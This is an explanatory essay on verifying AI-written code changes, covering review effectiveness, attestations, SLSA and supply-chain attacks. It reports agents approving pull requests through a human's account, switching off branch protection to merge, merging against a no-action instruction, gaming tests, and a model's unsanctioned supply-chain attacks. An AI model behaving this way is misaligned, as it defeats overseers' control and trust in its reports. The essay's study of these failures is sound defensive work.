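A model that reviews code for security does not need a rule for every sanitiser, so it might detect that the upload function compares text instead of directories even if nobody had written a rule about path separators. General-purpose AI code reviewers may catch the same mistake while looking for other bugs. *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, cites evidence that models can infer a developer's intent from the surrounding code. It also warns that they can reach wrong conclusions when they see only part of a program, and that reading more code costs more. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that models' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the context. A second review of the same change might therefore find a flaw that the first missed.

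AI systems can now find serious flaws in widely used software. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article by the security consultancy SRLabs, discusses Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Anthropic said it had validated more than 500, and that people checked the findings and helped with fixes. Since these were mature codebases, earlier reviews and scans had presumably missed many of the flaws.

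But the total does not measure recall, because it leaves out the flaws the model missed. A high count is good evidence that the model's reports deserve attention, but weak evidence that code is safe when the model reports nothing.

Outsiders also could not tell from the total number of findings how much safer the software had become. SRLabs cites a February 2026 post by Joe Malcolm, who looked up the three examples in Anthropic's report. None appeared to have a CVE number, and for two of them he could not find a release that included the fix. He suggested that the projects' maintainers might not have considered the problems as serious as Anthropic did. The findings could still be real, because a real flaw can lack a CVE number and a fix can take months to reach a release.

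False leads are another drawback. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, the first agent suggested 394 possible flaws in files that had passed the scanners. Attacks confirmed 120 of them and partly confirmed 20. Another 208 failed and 46 were inconclusive, although a failed attack does not prove that the code is safe. Maintainers who receive such reports have to work out which are real. SRLabs notes that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 to reduce the number of poor ones.

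SRLabs recommends that a team work on a finding only if it comes with evidence someone can check: a small program that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument that an outsider can reach the dangerous operation. For the upload function, a single request with the name `../up-private/key` would be enough. Anyone could rerun it, so the model's general reliability would not matter. A clean review provides no such check, so a team can estimate the review's value only by testing the same model and prompt on code with known flaws.

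A model that reads untrusted code may also treat comments, documentation and error messages as instructions, or accept false claims in them. Rule-based scanners mostly ignore such text, apart from special comments that turn off a warning. OWASP advises teams to treat everything in a repository as untrusted input when an AI system reads it. A clean result from a model is therefore weaker evidence when the author of the change may have written some of the text to influence the model.

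## What does a person's approval add?

When a reviewer approves a pull request, the platform stores the same record whether they spent an hour on the code or ten seconds. The approval can mean that the reviewer inspected the code for defects, judged that the change should exist, or accepted responsibility for it. A team that wants to replace human approvals with automated checks needs to know which of these it was relying on.

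Inspection is the easiest to automate. Tests, scanners and AI reviewers also check for mistakes, so they can replace a human inspector wherever they find at least as many important mistakes.

Deciding whether a change should be made at all requires knowing what the project is for. A reviewer may know that another team has already built the same feature, or that the company promised customers not to collect certain data. An automated check can use such facts only if somebody has written them down somewhere it can read, so it can replace part of this judgement but rarely all of it.

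Automated checks cannot accept responsibility, because a person or company still has to answer for the harm that a change causes. But someone can accept responsibility without reading the code. A manager could answer for everything that an automated gate admits, much as a factory manager answers for products they never inspected. (If an agent submits the approval through a person's account, nobody may have inspected or judged anything.)

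Suppose a colleague reviews the upload function. They may easily miss that the comparison in `path.startswith(BASE)` needs a slash after `/srv/up`, because the line looks like a standard guard. But if they helped set up the server, they may remember that it also has a directory called `/srv/up-private` and ask whether an upload could end up there, which would lead them to the flaw. An AI reviewer might notice the missing slash, but if it sees only the repository, it cannot know that the private directory exists.

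### How well reviewers find defects

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites two older studies at Microsoft. In one, developers said that finding defects was a main reason they reviewed code, but most of their comments were about style, small improvements and questions of intent. The other concluded that reviews rarely caught deep logic errors and were more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

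Comments alone do not show what share of defects reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many there were. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving reviewers code with a known flaw. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises one such experiment, in which developers often missed a common vulnerability that was easy to detect. Many more found it when the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability, so lack of skill cannot explain all the misses.

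*Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) tested a weaker hint in an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, made no significant further difference.

If "eight times" refers to probability, at most 12.5% of reviewers found a vulnerability without the request, since eight times any higher figure would exceed 100%. If it refers to odds, which experiments of this kind often report, that share could be higher. For example, multiplying the odds by eight would raise a detection rate of 30% to about 77%.

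This difference greatly affects how much an approval should count at a gate. Suppose reviewers find 10% of security flaws when nobody mentions security and 80% when somebody does, and never reject sound code. By the formula for a clean scan, an approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but the stored record looks the same in both. A team could therefore improve its evidence with little effort by asking reviewers a specific question, such as whether a user could make this code write outside its directory, and recording the answer. The question might lose its effect if reviewers saw it on every pull request, which a single experimental session cannot test.

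*First Come First Served* (2022) reports that a file's position in the list of changed files affects how people review it, and suggests that this also happens in changes with more files than its experiment used. If reviewers' attention runs out before the end of the list, the effect will be worst in large changes. Reviewers are also inconsistent, as METR found when maintainers rejected human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

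### Do people review AI-written code differently?

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review code with a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. Some participants saw a correct revision and others an incorrect one. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI system.

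Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The AI label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. This suggests that asking an agent for simpler changes would help reviewers more than marking its work as AI-written. However, it does not prove that labels never matter, and the one-click suggestions in the study are much smaller than most pull requests.

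*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reached a similar result on labels. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the code's author was a junior or a principal engineer, and whether the author had used AI. Seniority biased the reviews, but disclosing AI use did not. Agents' changes often go out under the user's name, so a reviewer may judge the code by the standing of someone who did not write it.

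A laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggests the opposite. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), its 28 participants could not reliably recognise AI-generated code without help. Those who knew the code's origin checked it more and repaired it better, but had a higher workload. The result may differ because participants were repairing code rather than deciding whether to accept it. According to the book, a label may lose its effect once nearly every change carries it.

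When asked directly, reviewers say that they are much more careful with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The survey also asked what they would usually do if part of a change was probably right but they could not verify it in time:

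| Response to remaining doubt | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

(The remaining respondents said that it varied.)

Respondents would also approve AI-written changes on different evidence from human-written ones. For human-written changes, 41.0% would most often approve because tests covered the risky behaviour, and 28.5% because they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, the figures were 23.8% and 55.2%. This shift is sensible because wrong patches often pass their tests, but it makes approval depend more on the reviewer's time and skill.

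Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that respondents described their behaviour in a survey and were not observed at work. Asking them the same question about a human author and then about an AI author may have prompted them to describe a difference, although they could also report none. Reviewers with thirty changes waiting may also act differently from how they describe themselves in a survey.

Project records do show people giving AI-generated code some extra attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which such code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. But many AI-written changes get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other agents, which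 leaves about 16% with a recorded human review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

The low figure may also reflect who submits the changes and what they contain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people with little ownership of a project's code got AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, possibly because they chose easy tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI-written and other pull requests in repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

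### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed observations come from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

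| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because the number of developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for close reading and handled the extra work by clicking "approve". A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but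 this probably doesn't explain the increase, because more careful reading should also have led to more comments.

The AI-written changes that people reviewed received slightly more attention than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They did not go through more rounds of review, unlike those in the conversation study. So reviewers may be somewhat more cautious with each AI-written change, as the survey respondents said, while the organisation inspects a smaller share of its code.

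The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, but their number grew. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the two weeks after a merge, the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

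These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human review had been the main barrier against visibly broken changes, reverts should have become more common when its coverage fell by 21 points. But AI review spread and the coding models improved during the same period, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of cutting human review. A better test would compare changes that people reviewed with similar changes that they did not.

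Flat reverts are also weak evidence about damage nobody has noticed, such as the flaw in the upload function. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss incidents, poor maintainability and many defects.

### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. An agent can read the whole file, the tests and the history of every function the change touches, then propose a fix and run the tests. It can do this for every commit, at any hour, and faster than a person can. He cites estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review and often wait more than a day for useful comments on their own changes.

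Monperrus is most persuasive about cases where people must review AI-written changes. If agents write faster than people can read, either changes wait in a queue or reviewers stop reading properly. Monperrus calls the resulting assurance "illusory". For the claim that such reviews become a formality, he cites a 2015 paper, which long predates coding agents. But data from He and colleagues, published a month after Monperrus's essay, fit his prediction well. An overloaded reviewer who must approve a change may do little more than click, leaving a record that suggests someone checked the code.

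His evidence that AI reviewers are good enough is weaker. He cites studies of AI review comments from 2022 and 2023, and current models are probably much better. But those studies assessed the systems' comments, and we can't tell from good comments on some flaws how many others the reviewer missed. A gate depends on how often an AI reviewer approves bad changes and blocks good ones. He also points out that agents solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, which shows that they can write fixes that pass tests but not that they can recognise a wrong fix.

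A model's verdict can change with the prompt and the context, so Monperrus is also wrong to claim that AI reviews are deterministic. He acknowledges several problems: a model may approve a change silently when a person would have admitted to being unsure, it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and hostile text in a pull request can manipulate it. To address the first, he proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and training reviewers to say when they do not know. He concedes that there is no complete defence against manipulation.

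### How well AI reviewers perform

The available measurements are mixed. The lower revert share Anthropic reported suggests that a team can rely heavily on AI review without visible failures becoming more common. But its engineers also used tests, a risk classifier and human approval, so the figure does not isolate the effect of AI review.

Other results show that repeated or confident AI approval can leave obvious faults in place. Repeated AI review did not catch the features missing from Shafique and colleagues' versions of `less` and `make`, and Agarwal and colleagues' AI judge missed faulty specifications that tests caught. Both tasks differ from reviewing a pull request.

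Measuring AI reviewers is difficult because someone has to decide whether each review was right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers on 90 patches. The three researchers divided the patches between them and checked the labels. But for one part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the descriptions of correct behaviour and scored the reviews against them, and no person checked the scores. If the reviewing and scoring models overlook the same kind of mistake, the reviewers will seem more accurate than they are. The paper also discloses that Shen develops the agent system whose review gate prompted the study.

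A team can avoid some of these problems by running its AI reviewer on its own past changes, including ones that later caused incidents. The team already knows which changes were bad, so it can count how many of them the reviewer would have approved. The incidents should be recent, because the model may have seen older public ones in training.

### The case for keeping people in the decision

The best argument for keeping human approval is that reviewers know things the repository does not contain, which matters even if they don't find more bugs. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 40.5% of the respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve mentioned missing project context, such as business rules and earlier technical decisions. This was the most common reason. 29.7% said there might be no author who could explain the change or answer for it, and 29.1% mentioned plausible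 code that turned out to be wrong.

Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, found similar views among 1,118 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer, who wanted to delegate work they could verify and keep judgement and accountability for themselves. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, likewise argue that people must remain central to setting goals, assessing security and approving changes. But neither work measures how many bad changes human approval keeps out, since the first reports developers' preferences and the second is a conceptual argument.

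METR's maintainers provide some direct evidence, because they rejected many patches that had passed the tests, some of them for poor quality. AI reviewers could apply some of the same standards if a project wrote them down. Monperrus would go further and move questions of architecture out of code review and into design documents and separate meetings. That would work for decisions that people can foresee, but not for the upload function, where nobody realised that a decision about `/srv/up-private` was needed until they saw the code.

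AI assistance could also weaken the human check it is supposed to support. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which agents prepare the review. One agent links a change to the wrong issue, and the change's author accepts the link without checking. Other agents rely on that link to summarise the change and assign reviewers, so the reviewers have the wrong expertise and the approver reads a clear account of the wrong problem. The example suggests that a reviewer should see the original request and the code before reading an AI summary.

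The two sides disagree less than the title of Monperrus' essay implies. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. He et al., who worry more about losing human review, recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip it and monitor which code people no longer read. Both sides would let an agent approve a routine change, such as a spelling correction in the documentation.

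The remaining dispute is over changes that look routine but are not. The upload function is eight lines long, passes its tests and adds an ordinary feature, so an automated gate might well class it as low risk, but the actual risk depends on what else is on the server. If only a colleague knows about the private directory, that colleague has to either review the change or record beforehand that code handling file paths on this server needs a person's approval.

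## How do we know the evidence is genuine and belongs to this change?

Suppose the agent corrects the upload function by adding the missing slash, so that it accepts only paths beginning with `/srv/up/`. A new test tries the name `../up-private/key` and passes because the function raises an error. The agent then pushes another commit to tidy the code and accidentally removes the slash. The test result is genuine, but it applies to the earlier commit, not the one about to be merged. A gate that checks only whether the test has ever passed on this pull request would admit the flawed code.

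A result can also stop applying even when nobody has edited the function. An outside package may change, or the release process may use something other than the code CI tested to build the file that customers run.

Stale evidence is common. At Bashi AI, the startup that Manji studied, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks because a later commit had changed the version under review. The cancellations affected 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 of these cases, the later commit only brought in recent changes from the main branch. One of the company's engineers said that approving again after an update that left the edits unchanged took "close to zero effort". Such a reapproval shows that someone accepted the new version, but it involves little new inspection.

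### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The upload functions with and without the slash therefore have different hashes. Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, identifies each commit by a hash, so a gate can compare the hash in a test result with the hash of the version it is about to admit.

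A hash identifies the version but not who ran the test, since anyone can write "passed" beside it. A digital signature links the result to its signer, who creates the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed text.

An attestation is a signed statement that someone ran a named check on an exact version of the code, with the result. For the upload function, it might contain:

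- the hash of the tested commit;
- the test command and the version of the test suite;
- the number of tests that ran and the result;
- the start and finish times;
- the signature of the CI service.

The gate checks that the signature is valid, that the hash matches the candidate change, and that the signer is authorized to sign for this check. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the statement. If the coding agent can read the key, it can sign a passing result for a test that never ran.

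### When a result expires

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that divides a repository into modules, usually directories, and works out which modules import code from which others. Assay ties each claim, such as "tests pass", to a hash of the module concerned and everything in the repository that the module depends on, directly or indirectly. The claim expires when that hash changes. A gate could instead discard every result whenever anything in the repository changes. This is safe, but correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation would force the team to repeat every check.

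Hashing only the module would be unsound. Suppose the corrected upload function reads its base directory from a separate configuration module, and someone changes the setting from `/srv/up` to `/srv`. The name `up-private/key` now gives `/srv/up-private/key`, which the function accepts because the path begins with `/srv/`. The function's file has not changed, so a claim tied to that file alone would still count as a pass. Assay's hash changes when the configuration module changes, so the old claim expires.

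Assay calculates these hashes starting with the modules that depend on nothing else, then combines each remaining module's hash with those of the modules it uses. Changing a module therefore also changes the hash of every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Modules that import each other share a single hash. Before editing a module, an agent can also use the calculation to see which existing results the edit would invalidate.

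Tiwari and colleagues tested the rule on five public projects. They assigned one claim to each module, picked four modules at random to edit, and repeated this 100 times.

| Project | Modules | Claims to recheck under Assay's rule | Necessary rechecks missed by hashing each module alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
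| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |

Hashing the whole repository would require rechecking every claim each time. The saving is large for FastAPI because most of its modules are small examples that nothing else uses, and small for Gin because four edits affect most of its seven modules. But real edits are not random, and a change to FastAPI's central package would affect 177 of its 195 modules, so a project whose developers work mainly on its core would save much less than the table suggests.

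Assay's gate also checks whether each claim is plausible. The command must look like a real test runner, it must succeed, and someone other than the claimant must accept the result. The number of tests also may not fall below the number in earlier evidence for the same code unless a person approves. This rule catches an agent that breaks the code, deletes the failing test and truthfully reports that all the remaining tests pass. It would not catch an agent that replaced a useful test with an empty one, since the count would stay the same. Tiwari and colleagues suggest recording the identity of each test to close this gap.

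In a trial on a twelve-file Python project, the gate admitted all three honest scenarios and blocked all nine dishonest or faulty ones. The nine included forged records, results from before the edit, self-approval and a fake test command. But Tiwari and colleagues wrote both the scripted cheating scenarios and the checks, and almost any gate would block some of the nine, such as submitting no evidence at all. The trial shows that the checks work as designed, but no AI agent took part, so it doesn't show whether they would stop an agent looking for a way around them.

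The tool has other limits. For most languages, it finds imports by searching for text patterns, so it can miss a dependency that the program loads while running, and an expired claim will then look current. Its hashes cover only files in the repository, so they don't change if an administrator creates the directory `/srv/up-private` on the server after the tests have run.

Assay also uses a single secret key both to sign its records and to check the signatures. Anyone who can read the key can forge a record. Tiwari and colleagues recommend giving the key to the process that runs the agent's commands and hiding it from the agent, but Assay does not enforce this.

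### From source code to the file that runs

Reviewers and scanners mostly examine source code, but users run a file that a build process makes from it. The XZ backdoor of 2024 exploited this difference. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning a maintainer's role, then published two releases with a backdoor that could let an attacker control a machine through SSH, the standard system for remote login.

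Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it during a build was only in the release archives. Building directly from the repository therefore produced a program without a working backdoor, and a reviewer who read only the repository could not have found the script. The archives carried Jia Tan's valid signature. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor before it reached most stable Linux distributions, after noticing that SSH logins had become slightly slow.

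Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the script. A difference alone would not have looked suspicious, because release archives often include automatically generated files that the repository lacks. A stronger rule would have required an independent service to make the archives from the repository. Jia Tan would then have had to put the script in the repository, where other developers could see it, though they might still have missed it.

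In-toto, a framework that Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, checks the steps between source code and release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier then checks that each record was signed by someone authorized in the plan, and that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If someone replaces a file between testing and packaging, the hashes do not match.

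SLSA (pronounced "salsa", for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well a project protects this route. Its central document is provenance, an attestation of which source and process produced a file. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, added levels for how a project manages its source code. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero for the build process, and SLSA's *Source* defines four for the source:

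| Level | Main requirement | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance exists | Helps catch mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit, but is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Users can detect tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from build steps | Tampering during the build becomes very difficult |
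| Source 1 | The project uses version control | Each revision has a permanent identity |
| Source 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each revision | Users can see when a branch changed, who changed it and which rules applied |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's stated rules | A revision went through those rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | No one person can change the branch alone |

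None of these levels guarantees that the code is good, because SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and producers who deliberately publish malicious software. The original upload function could meet Source Level 4 and Build Level 3 and still contain its flaw, and the provenance would accurately trace the flaw to its commit.

Source Level 4 is still useful for AI-written changes because it requires approval of the final revision and defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer's approval does not count. However, an organisation may exempt an authorised bot from the two-person rule. If a team turns off a control, its record of continuous enforcement restarts from a later revision.

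### True provenance on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid SLSA provenance. SLSA (2026) explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the repository, which caused TanStack's automation to run the attacker's code.
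2. That code put malicious files into a cache, a store of packages that later builds reuse.
3. The legitimate release process loaded the cache. The malicious code then searched the machine's memory for a token that identified the process to npm, and used it to publish the packages.

The provenance listed the correct repository, workflow and branch because the release came from TanStack's own process, which the attacker had taken over. It therefore did not help detect the attack. Build Level 3 requires a platform to stop one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and the shared cache violated that requirement. A valid signature does not show that the build platform was secure, so a gate that relies on provenance needs separate evidence about the platform.

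Reproducible builds can reveal tampering on the build platform. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit, which requires removing details such as the build time. Several people can then build the program independently and compare hashes. In the SolarWinds attack, an implant on the company's build platform added malicious code to each build. If one build service is compromised this way, its file will not match the others. But if the source itself is malicious, every builder will produce the same malicious file, as would have happened with the XZ archives if everyone had built from them.

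All the builders may also share a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. He also made it recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into any new version of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source, so that anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler would still produce a compromised one.

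David A. Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling as a test for this. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a different, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered and its builds are reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler's file exactly. A hidden alteration will cause a mismatch unless the second compiler contains the same one. The test is a partial answer because the tester still has to trust something, but an attacker now has to compromise two unrelated compilers.

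### A scanner that stole credentials

The tool that produces the evidence can itself be malicious. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that teams often run in CI. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, traces the attack to a misconfiguration in late February that exposed an access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the attackers used on 19 March.

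Many CI systems refer to a tool by a tag, a label such as a version number that normally points to one commit. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags for Trivy's GitHub component to malicious commits (elsewhere Aqua Security gives the number as 75), so they did not need to persuade anyone to install a new version. They copied the original authors' names, dates and messages to make the history look normal at a glance, but they could not copy GitHub's signatures on the original commits.

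When a team's CI ran the altered component, the component stole passwords and access tokens before running the real scan. The scan finished normally and gave the expected output. Its findings may have been accurate, but the attackers now had credentials that could let them later change the code or the evidence about it.

Aqua Security advises teams to specify the tool by its full commit hash instead of a tag, because a tag can be moved to a different commit. A hash would have protected teams that had chosen a safe version before the attack, but not teams that chose a malicious one. It also means that someone has to update the scanner deliberately. The attack is a good reason to run scanners without access to deployment keys or permission to write to the repository.

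### Whose approval was it?

At Bashi AI, the evidence problem concerned approvals from a person's GitHub account. The company's technical lead, Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions through his own login. From 28 September to 16 October 2026, when the approval rule also applied to administrators, his account approved 86 pull requests, excluding those from a dependency bot. Agent sessions submitted all of these approvals.

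All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October passed the gate. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by the lead. Of the 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on them, and 43 had reached production by the end of the study.

A person may still have made the decision in some of those 71 cases. Manji sometimes decided himself and had a session pass on the approval, and sometimes left the decision to the session, but he kept no record of which was which. The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but agents may have been involved in those too. One of the two engineers reported having agents read the edits, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checking their findings before posting.

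The agents could also change the rules, because the lead's account had administrator rights. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, scripts switched enforcement off before individual merges and back on afterwards, under a recorded emergency procedure.

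During this emergency, on 1 October, the merge script wrongly recorded four changes as having passed. The script was supposed to read the result of the required check on the latest commit, but after someone reran a failed job, it read a combined status for the pull request instead. Three of the four changes had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth before it was merged. The team changed the script to read the specific check.

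Manji found such cases by recomputing the gate's decision from GitHub's records, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. For each merged pull request, the method works as follows:

1. Find the final commit and the time of the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit from an account other than the author's. It must predate the merge, and the reviewer must not have replaced it with a later review. Cancelled approvals do not count.
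3. Collect every run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. If there is none, the change fails.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
5. Pass the change only if it has both the approval and the successful run.

Between 28 September and 2 October, 41 of 59 merges passed. Of the 18 that failed, 14 received approval only after the merge and four never received it. Some of the 18 also lacked a passing check. From 3 October, 267 of 273 merges passed. The six failures were among the pull requests that an agent had merged into one another outside the protected branches.

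Any team could run this audit on a schedule, since it needs only about a thousand requests to GitHub for 786 pull requests. But it checks only accounts, commits and times, so all 71 approvals submitted by agents pass. It also ignores the text of an approval. An engineer approved two changes on condition that the team first fix a misleading figure, but both were merged without the fix because the gate counted each conditional approval as a full one.

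The study covers one repository and three people, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers he surveyed. He had no transcripts from their machines and no official log of past changes to the protection settings, so he relied partly on a change log that agents had helped to write. No outside auditor has examined the evidence. We therefore can't infer from the figures how common the problem is elsewhere, but they do show that a gate can work as configured without establishing that two people were involved. Manji also had little reason to invent a finding that reflects badly on his own controls.

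### Keeping the author away from the checks

These cases support a general rule that the author of a change, whether a person or an agent, must not control the checks on it, the keys that sign the results or the records of what happened. Otherwise, the evidence is no stronger than the author's own claim.

Many projects keep their CI instructions in the same repository as the code, so an agent could alter the test command in the same pull request that the command is supposed to test. The gate should take the instructions from the main branch or require separate approval for any edit to them. It should also record what each check contained. At Bashi AI, the required check `test` was a single job until 7 October and a summary of several jobs afterwards, so a pass under that name did not always mean the same thing.

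Written instructions to agents are a poor substitute for technical enforcement. In August, a Bashi AI agent merged two pull requests even though it had been told to do research and take no action. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but only three were fully enforced by technical controls. The other 42 relied at least partly on an agent reading and following the text.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts. Separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, where permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. The team therefore has to count only approvals from a list of people, and allow only people to change the protection settings. Agents can still write code, comment and merge changes that have the right approvals.

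Wang and colleagues' prototype applies a related safeguard to the admission decision. If the project has changed since the agent prepared a proposal, someone must update the proposal or compare it with the current version before it can be admitted. When a team undoes a change, the prototype keeps the old evidence but rechecks whether it still applies.

None of this protects against a person who approves whatever an agent recommends, or an administrator who overrides the gate. A team can also know the right arrangement and still not put it in place. Agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead's account three days after the study ended.

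## Is evidence worth less when the author is trying to pass?

A pass looks the same whoever wrote the change, but it is weaker evidence if the author was aiming for the pass itself. An honest author tries to do what the requester asked and sometimes makes mistakes. An optimising author tries to pass the checks and keeps changing the code until it does. A hostile author wants to get harmful code into the system and writes it so that the checks won't catch it.

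Suppose the gate now tests the upload function with the name `../up-private/key`. An honest author who had overlooked that case responds to the failure by adding the missing slash. An optimising author might only add a line that rejects any name containing `up-private`. The test then passes, but users can still write to other neighbouring directories whose names begin with `up`, such as `/srv/up2`. A hostile author would find out which names the gate tests and leave the function open to a different one.

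As with a clean scan, the value of a pass depends on how often unsafe versions get one. Suppose that sound versions always pass and that an unsafe version written by an honest author passes 5% of the time:

| Author of an unsafe change | Chance of getting a pass | Odds that the change is unsafe, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one try | 5% | One-twentieth of the odds before |
| Optimising, 20 independent tries | 64% | About two-thirds of the odds before |
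| Hostile, knows the checks | Close to 100% | Almost unchanged |

The same agent can start a task like the honest author and act like the optimising one after several failures. Evidence other than tests is also affected, since agents add assumptions to difficult proofs and a hostile author may forge records. Hostile behaviour can occur without a human attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

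### Twenty tries at a gate

The 64% in the table comes from the chance that all 20 tries fail. Each unsafe version fails with probability 0.95, so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

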